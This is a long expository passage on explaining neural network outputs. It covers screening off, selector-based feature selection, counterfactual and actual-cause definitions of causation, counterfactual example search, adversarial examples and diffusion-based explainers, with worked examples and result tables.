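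for at least some values. This solves the problem of exclusive-or, because once we know *b*, the value of *a* settles the output. It also removes the day of the week from the bank's list, because income screens it off.

The test needs inputs that agree on every feature except one, and these are hard to find. Almost no collection of photographs contains two that differ in only one pixel. The test also fails when two features always agree, like *b* and *c* in the earlier example, because it counts both as irrelevant even if the network relies on them.

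One way out is to hold less fixed. Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, hold only the true label fixed. They also test properties of the whole image, such as the size of an object or the symmetry of a skin lesion, and not single pixels. They justify the test with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing helps determine another:

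- The true label influences what the image looks like, including the property we are testing and all the properties independent of it.
- The true labels also influence the training set, which determines the network's weights.
- The weights and some properties of the image determine the network's output.

To decide whether the diagram has an arrow from the tested property to the output, Reimers and colleagues use a principle from Salmon's teacher Reichenbach: if two things are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or something else causes both. The output cannot cause the property, since the network computes the output afterwards. In the diagram, only the true label could cause both. So if the property and the output are still dependent among images with the same label, the property must be a cause of the output. In Salmon's terms, the test is whether the label screens off the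 property from the output.

To check the method, the researchers trained a tiny network to tell noisy pictures of a box from noisy pictures of a cross. They built the network so that it could detect only one of the seven small pixel patterns that occur in every box and in no cross. All seven patterns were almost perfectly correlated with the network's score, so correlation could not reveal which one it used. Within each class, however, only the pattern stored in the network's weights was still related to the score.

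They then tested two published classifiers that recognise 80 kinds of object in photographs. The table gives the number of kinds for which each property was relevant to the classifier's score.

| Property of the object | ML-GCN classifier | SRN classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |

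ML-GCN's training included randomly flipping images from left to right, so it makes sense that whether an object is in the left or right half hardly matters. The one exception is the computer mouse. Vertical position matters much more, although ideally a classifier would recognise an object anywhere in the picture.

I put less weight on their other results. They found no sign that a classifier distinguishing two species of sparrow used the birds' yellow or white markings, the main visible differences between the species. But they had only 120 images, which may be too few to detect a real dependence. They also found that the symmetry of a skin lesion was relevant to one diagnosis but not to another. The p-value for the positive result was 0.022, which is fairly weak evidence.

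The method needs only a set of labelled images in which someone has measured the property, and no access to the weights. Because the images do not have to be altered, it can test properties that we cannot change separately. To make a symmetrical lesion asymmetrical, for example, we would also have to change its border and perhaps its area and colour.

But the argument depends on the label being the only common cause. Suppose objects lower in a photograph tend to be closer to the camera and so look larger. A classifier that responded only to an object's area would then give different scores to high and low objects of the same kind, and vertical position would test as relevant. This could explain some of the 51 cases. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that their method can pick out several redundant versions of one property, and leave separating them to future work. This problem did not arise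 in the box-and-cross example because the noise was independent across pixels.

Holding the label fixed also brings back the problem of exclusive-or. Suppose the true labels follow exclusive-or, and a network classifies every input correctly, giving all inputs in a class the same score. The test can only detect features that make the score vary within a class, so it finds none relevant here.

Finally, the researcher has to think of the property before testing it. The result also describes the network's behaviour over many images, so we cannot tell from it what drove the output for any one of them.

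### Searching for a small set

We can instead search, for each input, for a small set of features whose values make the others irrelevant. If S is the set and x_S its values in the input x, we want

P(Y | x_S) = P(Y | x).

For the small classifier's output on (1,1,1), the smallest sets are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. For exclusive-or, the smallest set correctly contains both features.

Searching through all the possible sets takes too long for large inputs, so Chen and colleagues (2018), in the influential early paper *Learning to Explain*, trained a second network, called a selector, to choose the set. The selector receives the whole input and picks a fixed number of features. A third network, the predictor, receives the input with all other features blanked out and predicts the original network's output. Training adjusts the selector and the predictor together to make the predictions as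 accurate as possible. The selector can then choose features for a new input in a single step. This method requires a large sample of the original network's inputs and outputs, but not its weights.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, placed an information bottleneck on the input itself. This version of the bottleneck yields a list of features because it lets through only those associated with predictive activity deeper in the network.

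### How a selector can give away the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained the *Learning to Explain* method on handwritten digits and let the selector pick only one pixel per image. The predictor still identified 96 per cent of the digits correctly. Nobody could recognise a digit from the brightness of one pixel, so the selector had in effect classified the digit itself and passed the answer to the predictor through the position of the pixel it picked.

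This can happen with the small classifier if the selector reveals *c* whenever the output is 1 and nothing whenever the output is 0. The predictor can then be right every time just by checking whether anything is visible. According to this method, *c* alone explains the output for (1,1,1), although *c* = 1 by itself makes an output of 1 only 50 per cent likely. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best strategy reveals at most one feature for every input if the input fixes the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises the selector for each extra feature.

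They also found that a selector can leave out features that determine which other features matter. Troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury, might be such a feature for patients with chest pain. A heart scan may best predict whether a patient will die if troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may do so if it is normal. A selector can reveal only the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and only the X-ray for the rest. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which test it receives, so troponin never appears on the list, even though it matters for every patient.

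Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, define encoding in terms of conditional dependence. Roughly, a selection of features encodes the answer if knowing which features were chosen still helps to predict the outcome once we know their values. In Salmon's terms, the values do not screen off the choice from the outcome. They also found this kind of encoding in explanations that large language models generated.

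Jethani and colleagues proposed a remedy, which is to train the predictor on features that a coin toss picks, regardless of the input. The choice of features then carries no information, and the predictor has to learn what the values themselves indicate. If we reveal only that *c* = 1, a well-trained predictor of this kind gives an output of 1 a probability of 1/2, so the trick no longer works. They use such a predictor both to check other methods and to train a better selector. *Don't be fooled* (2023) uses one to evaluate feature attribution methods in general, by turning their scores into sets of features. (Conditional Shapley values, which come up later, also rely on probabilities given some of the features.)

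*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) adds a check that the features left out predict the output badly. This makes it harder for a selector to succeed with one arbitrary pixel, since the rest of the image still shows the digit. But it penalises a good choice if the input contains the same information twice, because the copy left out still predicts the output.

Random selection does not solve every problem. Even a small image has so many possible sets of pixels that the predictor is trained on almost none of them and has to extrapolate to the rest. A perfect predictor would still learn only the frequencies in the data. In the earlier example, *b* and *c* agree in all four inputs, and the classifier multiplies *c* by zero. In that data, an output of 1 is certain once we know that *a* = 1 and *c* = 1, so the set {*a*, *c*} passes the test perfectly, although changing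 *c* can never change the classifier's output.

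## The counterfactual account

A counterfactual account excludes *c* from the list in the last example, because the output would have been the same without *c* = 1. The idea goes back to David Hume, who wrote of causes and effects in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lawyers call it the but-for test, as in "but for the faulty brakes, the crash would not have happened".

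### The closest worlds

To use this idea, we need to know when a claim about what would have happened is true. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, ranked possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) by their overall similarity to the actual world. On his account, "If A were true, C would be true" holds if some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. It also holds trivially if A is impossible. If there are closest worlds where A is true, the first condition means that C is true in all of them.

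Suppose a spark and a fire both occurred. The fire *causally depends* on the spark if there is no fire in the closest worlds without the spark.

The ranking also implies that the storm would still have come if the barometer had not dropped. For Lewis, a world where the pressure falls and the barometer fails is closer to ours than one where the pressure never falls. He therefore rejects reasoning backward from a steady barometer to steady pressure, and from there to no storm. His closest worlds match ours until just before the event we are imagining away, then differ through a small violation of natural law. This works even if the barometer is in fact perfect, a case that Salmon's screening-off rule could not handle.

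Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences leads from the first to the second, even if the second does not itself depend on the first. Suppose a hospital has a backup generator that starts only if the main generator stops. The lights do not depend on the main generator, because the backup would have powered them if it had stopped. But they do depend on the current in the main generator's cable, because if the cable had broken, the main generator would have kept running and the backup would have stayed off. The current in turn depends on the main generator, so the main generator is a cause of the lights being on.

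Chains do not help when two sufficient causes operate side by side. Lewis set such cases aside because he had no firm opinions about them. He later wrote in *Causation as Influence* (2004) that the simplest counterfactual analysis obviously breaks down.

### Interventions

Overall similarity is vague, and Lewis thought that causation inherits the vagueness. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, relied instead on the idea of an ideal experiment. He holds that an explanation must answer "what if things had been different" questions. His example is the electric field around a long charged wire, which has the strength

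E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The formula gives the actual field, but it also implies that doubling the charge would double the field. Whether the wire is copper or iron makes no difference, so the metal is no part of the explanation.

To find out whether X explains Y, we imagine an *intervention* on X. This is a process that meets three conditions:

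- It changes X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
- If it affects Y at all, it does so only through X, and it leaves Y's other causes alone.
- It is not correlated with Y's other causes.

Turning a barometer's needle by hand does not bring on a storm, so the barometer does not explain the storm. Such an intervention can also be a natural event, with no person involved. Woodward's conditions for an intervention mention causes, so he does not claim to reduce causation to something simpler. But we can apply them without already knowing whether the variable being changed causes the outcome.

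Where Lewis compares an event's presence with its absence, Woodward looks for a pattern across many values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes the pattern as a generalisation E = f(C), which must correctly predict how E would change under at least some interventions on C. Hooke's law does this for a spring until we stretch the spring so far that it breaks. (Stefan Buijsman has since applied Woodward's account to explanations of AI.)

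### Why the account suits networks

In most fields, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A patient either takes a drug or does not, so we never see both outcomes for the same patient. Researchers therefore use averages over groups, as Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) explain in *From What Ifs to Insights*. With a neural network, we can change one number in the input, run the network again and see both outputs.

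This edit meets all of Woodward's conditions. We make the change ourselves, it can affect the output only through that input feature, and the other features stay the same. If the network is deterministic, running it on the edited input gives the exact counterfactual output. The generalisation E = f(C) is the function the network computes, which returns an output for every input we can enter, though not necessarily a sensible one.

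This way we learn about the network, not the world. If a loan applicant really earned more, she would probably save more too, but the test changes her income figure and leaves her savings figure alone. Mothilal and Tan likewise assume that any feature can change without the others. Shmueli and colleagues add that a network's predictions rest on correlations in its training data. A change that improves the prediction may therefore not improve the real outcome.

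### Redundant features

The small classifier outputs 1 if 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c ≥ 0.5, so it output 1 when it received (1,1,1).

| Features changed to 0 | New input | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0,1,1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| b | (1,0,1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| c | (1,1,0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| b and c | (1,0,0) | 0.4 | 0 |

Changing *a* alone flips the output, so *a* = 1 is a but-for cause. Changing only *b* or only *c* does not flip it, because the other is still 1. Someone who tests the features one at a time will therefore list only *a*, even though an output of 1 also requires at least one of *b* and *c* to be 1.

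McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, describes a case in which a loan system rejects an applicant and gives a short employment contract as the reason. The system would have rejected the applicant anyway because of their ethnicity. An auditor who changed only the applicant's ethnicity would see no change in the decision and might conclude that the system does not discriminate. The auditor would have to change the contract and the ethnicity together to detect the discrimination.

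Woodward avoids cases of this kind in his 1997 essay by discussing only general facts, such as regularities and averages. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, take them on directly. They describe a situation with structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. To represent an intervention, we replace a variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculate the rest. The value X = x is then an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

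- *Fact.* X really had the value x, and the outcome really occurred.
- *Difference.* We can set some other variables W to values w such that changing X from x to another value then removes the outcome.
- *Stability.* If X keeps the value x, the outcome still occurs when we set all or only some of W to w, even if we also return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
- *Minimality.* If the cause consists of several variables, no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

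The difference condition is the but-for test under altered circumstances. The stability condition rules out alterations that would change the outcome on their own. If W is empty, the difference condition is the ordinary but-for test, so any single value that is a but-for cause is also an actual cause.

To test whether *b* = 1 is an actual cause, we let W be *c* and set *c* to 0. The output then equals *b*, so changing *b* changes the output. While *b* is 1, the output stays 1 whether *c* is 0 or 1, so the result is stable. Hence *b* = 1 is an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is *c* = 1. Halpern and Pearl likewise count both matches as causes when two arsonists each drop a match that would have burned down the forest on its own.

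A feature can have a weight in the sum without being an actual cause. The classifier outputs 0 for (1,0,0). Under Salmon's model, *a* = 1 is relevant to that output because it changes the probability. But *a* = 1 is not an actual cause, because switching *a* to 0 lowers the sum and so can never change the output from 0 to 1.

### Hidden units as evidence

In Halpern and Pearl's best-known example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Both throws are accurate, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people would say that only Suzy's throw caused the shattering. But if the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, the children have identical roles and both throws count as causes. To distinguish them, Halpern and Pearl add a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit, so the actual value of its variable is 0. If we imagine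 that Suzy did not throw, but set this variable back to 0, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw fails the stability condition.

The same thing can happen inside a network. A network could agree with the small classifier on all eight inputs but work in two steps. One hidden unit copies *b*. Another copies *c* when *b* is 0 and otherwise stays at 0. The output is 1 if *a* is 1 and at least one of these units is 1. For (1,1,1), the first unit is on and the second is off. If we include the units among the variables, *b* = 1 is an actual cause of the output and *c* = 1 is not. We get the same result using Lewis's chains. But no experiment on the inputs alone could distinguish this network from the original classifier.

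Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims are relative to a model, and think people should argue about which model is better. If we treat the network as a single function of its inputs, *b* and *c* have equal causal status. Someone who cannot look inside the network has to treat it this way, but doing so discards evidence about which of two redundant features produced the output.

### Too many causes

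The definition's main problem is that it counts factors that seem to do nothing as causes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches match. Suppose the left switch is at 1 and the others are at −1. The lamp is on because the middle and right switches match, and the left switch seems to play no part. But if we move the middle switch to 1, the lamp stays on only because the left switch matches it, so the definition counts the left switch's position as an actual cause.

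In another of Halpern's examples, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. The loser's two supporters are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if we add a third candidate who gets no votes. If eight of the winner's supporters had chosen the third candidate, the result would have been 9–2–8. If one of the loser's supporters had also chosen the third candidate, the vote would have been tied.

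For a network that classifies images, the list of causes could include so many pixels that it becomes useless. Suppose that changing a certain group of pixels flips the output, but changing only some of them does not. A theorem of Halpern's then implies that every pixel in the group is an actual cause. A large image may have very many such groups, which together could cover most of it.

One response is to keep the long list but grade its members. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause a *degree of responsibility* of

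1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on that cause. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each of the eleven has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six has a degree of 1. For the small classifier at (1,1,1), *a* has a degree of 1, and *b* and *c* have 1/2 each. A pixel that matters only after we change 999 others would get 1/1000.

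Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that this measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility. But the measure does not solve the problem of the lamp. The left switch gets a degree of 1/2, because we have to move only one other switch to make it matter. That is the same degree that *b* gets, although *b* actually adds to the classifier's sum.

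*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) contains a different criticism. Suppose players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three get a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, which is a player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. This takes every responsible group into account.

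Another response is to restrict the settings we may consider. Halpern and Pearl's first definition, from 2001, required the output to stay the same only when we set all of W to w. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1 or if *c* is 1. On the input (1,0,1), the 2001 definition counts *a* = 1 as a cause, because *a* would matter if *b* were 1 and *c* were 0. The later wording excludes it, because the output is 0 if we change *c* to 0 and leave *b* at 0. Mothilal and Tan use the original wording for networks, so their definition still counts such inputs as causes.

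Halpern and Pearl also let the modeller rule out some settings. If a neighbour promises to water a plant and forgets, the plant's death depends on his failure to water it, but it depends equally on Vladimir Putin's. We can exclude Putin's failure by disallowing the setting in which he waters the plant. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) develops this idea by adding a theory of what is normal.

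An obvious rule for a network is to allow only realistic inputs, which would prevent us from changing *b* or *c* alone if the two agree in every realistic input. Only the pair would then count as a cause, even for the earlier classifier that multiplies *c* by zero. We would then lose the main advantage of interventions, which is that they can show which of two correlated features a network uses.

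Halpern's 2015 definition is stricter in a different way. We may hold other variables at their actual values while we test a factor, but may not move them to new ones. If we treat the network as a single function, the causes of its output are the minimal sets of features whose joint change flips that output. For (1,1,1) these are {*a*} and {*b*, *c*}, so *b* = 1 is only part of a cause. The lamp's left switch and the votes for the losing candidate are no longer causes.

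This version also distinguishes features that are both needed from features where either one is enough. For (1,1,0), *a* and *b* are two causes, because changing either flips the output. For (1,1,1), *b* and *c* together form one cause. This version seems the best of the definitions for listing a network's inputs, provided the list keeps such groups together. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

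### Different from what?

All of these definitions compare what happened with some alternative, and they mostly leave the choice of alternative to us. A binary feature has only one other value, but an age or the brightness of a pixel has many. McDonnell recalls the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that is trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet patch. The patch's being scarlet rather than colourless explains the peck, but its being scarlet rather than crimson does not. Similarly, a pixel might count as a cause if we replace it with black but not with a slightly darker grey.

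Whether a feature counts as a cause can also depend on which values *other* features could have taken. In an example of Halpern's, one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, a second dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. This works like a classifier with two inputs and a threshold. The first company is a but-for cause. On the two earlier definitions, the second company is also a cause if the first could have dumped, say, 70 kilograms, but not if the first could only have dumped 100 or nothing. On the 2015 definition, the second company is not a cause in either case.

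We also have to choose the alternative outcome. Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest that burned in June after a wet April. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. The rain is a cause of the forest burning in June rather than May, but not of it burning at all. Similarly, changing *b* alone in (1,1,1) lowers the classifier's sum from 0.6 to 0.5 but leaves its output at 1, so *b* is a but-for cause of the exact sum but not of the output. When a network classifies handwritten digits, a pen stroke may explain why it outputs 7 rather than 1, but not why it outputs 7 rather than 9.

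Finally, we may need to decide what counts as close. This doesn't matter when we change one given feature to one given value and keep the rest, but it does when we compare different ways of flipping the output. If we count the features that change, the closest input to (1,1,1) with an output of 0 is (0,1,1), which points to *a*. If we instead count a change in *a* as three times as large as a change in *b* or *c*, perhaps because *a* is hard to change in real life, the closest such input is (1,0,0), which points to *b* and *c*. Nothing in the network determines which measure is correct, but a method that searches for the closest input with a different output, such as that of Sandra Wachter and colleagues, needs one.

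## Finding the smallest change that flips a network's output

Shmueli and colleagues trace the search for counterfactual examples to Martens and Provost, who looked for words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it as adult content. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) extended the search to numerical inputs. In a typical result, a bank refused an applicant a loan because her income was £30,000, and would have lent to her at £45,000.

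### The search

Suppose a network *f* receives the input x, and we want to know what would have given the output y′ instead. Wachter and colleagues look for the counterfactual example x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalizes missing the target output, and d is the distance between the counterfactual example and the original. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is small, the sum is lowest when the input is almost unchanged, even if the output is still wrong. The search therefore raises λ in steps until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

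This search works like training, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed, so an algorithm that can train the network can usually run the search too. Wachter and colleagues use a standard one called ADAM. Such algorithms improve the input in small steps and can stop at one that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so the search starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The features that differ between x and x′ make up the list.

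As a first choice of distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k.

MAD_k, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median distance of the feature's values in the data from their median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies a lot. When more than half the people share a value, as often happens with yes-or-no features, MAD_k is zero and the formula has to be adjusted.

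### A law student's predicted grades

One example from Wachter and colleagues is a small network with 941 weights that predicts the first-year grades of American law students. Its inputs are a student's race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). An output of 0 means average grades. For one black student with a GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28, the output was −0.77. Wachter and colleagues used three measures of distance to search for the smallest change to the inputs that would make the output 0.

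| Distance | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original input) | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Sum of squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Sum of squared changes, scaled by spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Sum of absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The first distance treats one point of GPA like one point on the LSAT, although LSAT scores vary far more, and it produces a GPA above the usual maximum of 4. Scaling corrects this. The third distance also leaves the GPA unchanged, so only two features change instead of three. This student would have had an average prediction with an LSAT score of 33.5 and a different race.

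The network codes race as 0 or 1, but the first searches returned meaningless values for it, such as −0.3. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input.

The list shows that the prediction for this student depends on race. For a white student whose output was 0.17, the same search changed only the LSAT score. Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding from such a list that race was irrelevant. A closest counterfactual example shows one way to change the output and can omit a feature that the network uses heavily.

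### How the distance picks the features

A simpler case shows why the distance matters so much. Suppose a loan applicant's score has to rise by 5 points. Each extra £1,000 of income adds 2 points, and each extra £1,000 of savings adds 1. The MAD is £1,000 for income and £4,000 for savings.

| Distance | Change in income | Change in savings | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | +£2,000 | +£1,000 | income, savings |
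| Sum of absolute changes | +£2,500 | none | income |
| Sum of absolute changes, scaled by MAD | none | +£5,000 | savings |

When distance is measured by summing squared changes, the smallest change that flips the output alters every feature that has any weight in the network's score. Summing absolute changes instead favors altering only the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance, so a network that adds up a hundred features would typically give a list of one changed feature. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of how many features the network uses.

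These lists are related to the but-for causes of the last section. If every feature has only two values, the closest counterfactual example gives a minimal set of features whose joint change flips the output. Restoring any of the changed features would bring the example closer to the original, so it must undo the flip. With numerical features, the set may not be minimal. For example, the first row of the table lists both income and savings, although a larger change in either one would have been enough.

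### Asking for several examples

Since one example can hide so much, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several, and different random starting points may supply them. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, searches for a whole set at once. It minimises the average penalty for missing the target output, plus the average distance from the original, minus a reward for diversity. For two examples at distance d from each other, the reward is proportional to

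1 − 1/(1 + d)².

DiCE's diversity score for two counterfactual examples is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. For larger sets, DiCE uses the determinant of a matrix of pairwise closeness values.

Suppose we ask for two examples for the small classifier's output on (1,1,1), and measure distance by the number of features that differ. The pair (0,1,1) and (1,0,0) differs in all three features, which gives a reward of 15/16. The pair (0,1,1) and (0,0,1) is just as close to the original on average, but differs in only one feature, so its reward is 3/4. DiCE's objective therefore favours the first pair, whose examples change the sets {*a*} and {*b*, *c*}, which are exactly the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition.

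A third example, however, must either repeat one of these or include a needless change. For instance, (0,0,1) changes *b* when changing *a* is enough. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) regards how many examples to show people, and which ones, as an open question.

### When the nearest flip is invisible

The same search on an image classifier usually returns a picture that looks identical to the original. Researchers have studied such pictures since 2014 and call them adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies.

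Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a network's score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that near this image the score behaves like a weighted sum of these values, with weights of about 0.01 in size. If we shift every value by 0.004 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by about 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. Each shift is about one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which is too small for anyone to notice.

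The straight-line distance between the two images is about 1.5. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.7 and moves the score by only about 0.03. A search for the smallest change that flips the output will therefore choose the invisible one, which alters every pixel and so doesn't help identify what drove the output.

### A bad explanation or a true report?

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but they suggest two reasons why it does not explain anything. The first is that researchers who study adversarial examples mostly use distances that favour small changes to many features. The second is that the altered images fall slightly outside the space of real images, so they are not possible worlds in the relevant sense.

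Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Su and colleagues changed one pixel per image and caused a misclassification in most cases. These changes were sparse and visible, but no more enlightening. As for possible worlds, other researchers have printed adversarial images and found that photographs of them taken with cheap cameras still fool networks. Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the features mean. "Income" means something to a loan applicant, while the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing. On their view, we can't explain an image classifier until we can tell what its hidden layers represent.

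In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) support the claim that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are mathematically alike. They identify conditions under which popular methods for finding each are equivalent, and they give an upper bound on the distance between the solutions in other cases.

Freiesleben objects that the same search can find two different kinds of example. If a classifier is always right, the closest image to a handwritten 3 that it classifies as a 9 will be a picture of a 9. This image is a counterfactual example but not an adversarial one, because the classifier has made no mistake. He therefore defines an adversarial example as a nearby input that the network gets wrong, and a counterfactual example as the closest input with a different output, whether or not that output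 is correct. The distinction does not depend on meaningless features, since an applicant could also deceive a bank's network by claiming to have two more pets than she does.

This settles the terminology, but an image can satisfy both definitions, and we still need to know what we can learn from it. That depends partly on why adversarial examples exist, which is controversial, and Freiesleben reports several theories. Szegedy and colleagues thought that adversarial examples lie in improbable regions that the training data does not cover. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the near-linear behaviour in the arithmetic above. Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on patterns in the training data that do predict the right answer, but that people don't use and small changes can destroy.

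If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the invisible change may alter the same patterns that led the network to classify the original image as it did. The adversarial example then correctly identifies what the network used, but in terms of patterns we cannot interpret. If Szegedy and colleagues are right, the example mostly describes how the network behaves on inputs it would rarely receive. The counterfactual claim is true in both cases, because the output really would have been different, so adversarial examples are not false explanations. However, they do not provide a short list of changes that we can understand, which the remedies below try to supply.

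### Staying near the data

One remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from the training data. According to Freiesleben, some methods use the distance from the nearest training example, while others restrict which paths can lead to the counterfactual example. This can prevent absurd suggestions for tables of personal data, such as a GPA of 5.3.

Requiring the changed input to be close to a training example works less well for images. If the original image was in the training set, an adversarial version of it meets this requirement because it is extremely close to the original. We can instead require the result to resemble training images of the target class. Van Looveren and Klaise did this for handwritten digits, using typical examples of each class as guides, and their search turned a 6 into a 5 by changing the line at the lower left. But a stronger pull towards typical examples also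 changes more details that the network may ignore. In the extreme case, we would return a real image from the target class, which differs from the original in almost everything.

### Training against small perturbations

Another remedy is to change the network. In adversarial training, engineers repeatedly generate adversarial examples and train the network to classify them correctly. If this succeeds, invisible changes no longer flip the output. The smallest change that does is then larger, and people are more likely to recognise it.

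The drawback of training a more robust network is that we then explain a different network from the original. A hospital would still not know why its current network classified an X-ray as abnormal. Freiesleben similarly worries that a substitute used to explain a network may not be faithful enough to the original.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise called SCE. This method trains a smoother copy to imitate the network on altered images, including adversarial examples. SCE uses the copy only to guide its search, which continues until the original network's output flips. On synthetic images of squares, SCE flipped the output for every image, but for only 2 per cent of them without the smoothing.

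### Searching with a generative model

Most recent methods for images use a generative model, a second network that has learned to produce realistic pictures. *LeapFactual* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using one. We can place the generative model in front of the classifier, so that the search covers only pictures that model can produce, or we can train the generative model on the classifier's outputs.

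The usual choice is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiME, the first method to use one for this purpose, adds noise to the original image and then removes it in steps, using the classifier's gradient at each step to steer the image towards the target class. The changes often spread over the whole image.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) restricts each step to the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest, such as the top 5 per cent when the task is to add or remove a smile. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level instead of gradually removing it. It makes at most 15 small changes and stops as soon as the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.85.

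The table shows results on celebrity face photographs from the CelebA dataset, for a classifier that predicts whether the person is smiling. FID compares the statistics of the altered images with those of real ones, and lower is better. The last column gives the average number of facial attributes that changed.

| Method | Outputs flipped | FID | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 3.72 |
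| ACE | 97.6% | 1.27 | 2.94 |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 2.98 | 2.24 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 2.78 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 1.71 |

FiRe flipped every output on chest X-rays from which it had to remove a pacemaker, with a better FID than MaskDiME (17.4 against 22.0). It took about six minutes to produce a thousand examples of smiles added or removed, roughly a third of MaskDiME's time. MaskDiME has results on a wider range of images, including street scenes and pairs of similar animals. It flipped 99.7 per cent of outputs between sorrel horses and zebras, while DiME flipped none, but RCSB's images had a much better FID (8.0 against MaskDiME's 32.5).

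These pictures are impressive, but the last column of the table gives reason to doubt that the changes show what drove the output. All five methods flip the same classifier on the same task, yet DiME changes more than twice as many attributes as FiRe, so at least some of DiME's changes must be unnecessary for the flip. A short list does not prove that a method has found the right features either, because the experimenters choose how many pixels may change. FiRe's limit is 5 per cent for smiles, 12 per cent for age and 20 per cent for pacemakers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has correct answers to check such explanations against.

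### Realistic but still adversarial

A flip found with a generative model can still rely on adversarial tricks. To test for them, Bender and colleagues trained another copy of each network, starting from different random weights, and counted how many of the successful flips also worked on the copy. A flip that fails on the copy probably exploited a quirk of the original's weights.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
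|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% |
| Smiling, with a misleading tag | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 100% |
| Tumours in tissue samples | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 100% |

In the second task, the researchers added a copyright tag to the photographs and made it correlate with smiling, so that the classifier learned to rely on the tag. DiME flipped 88.5 per cent of the outputs, but only about one in eight of those flips worked on the copy. All of SCE's flips worked on it, though in the tumour task SCE flipped only 53 per cent of outputs.

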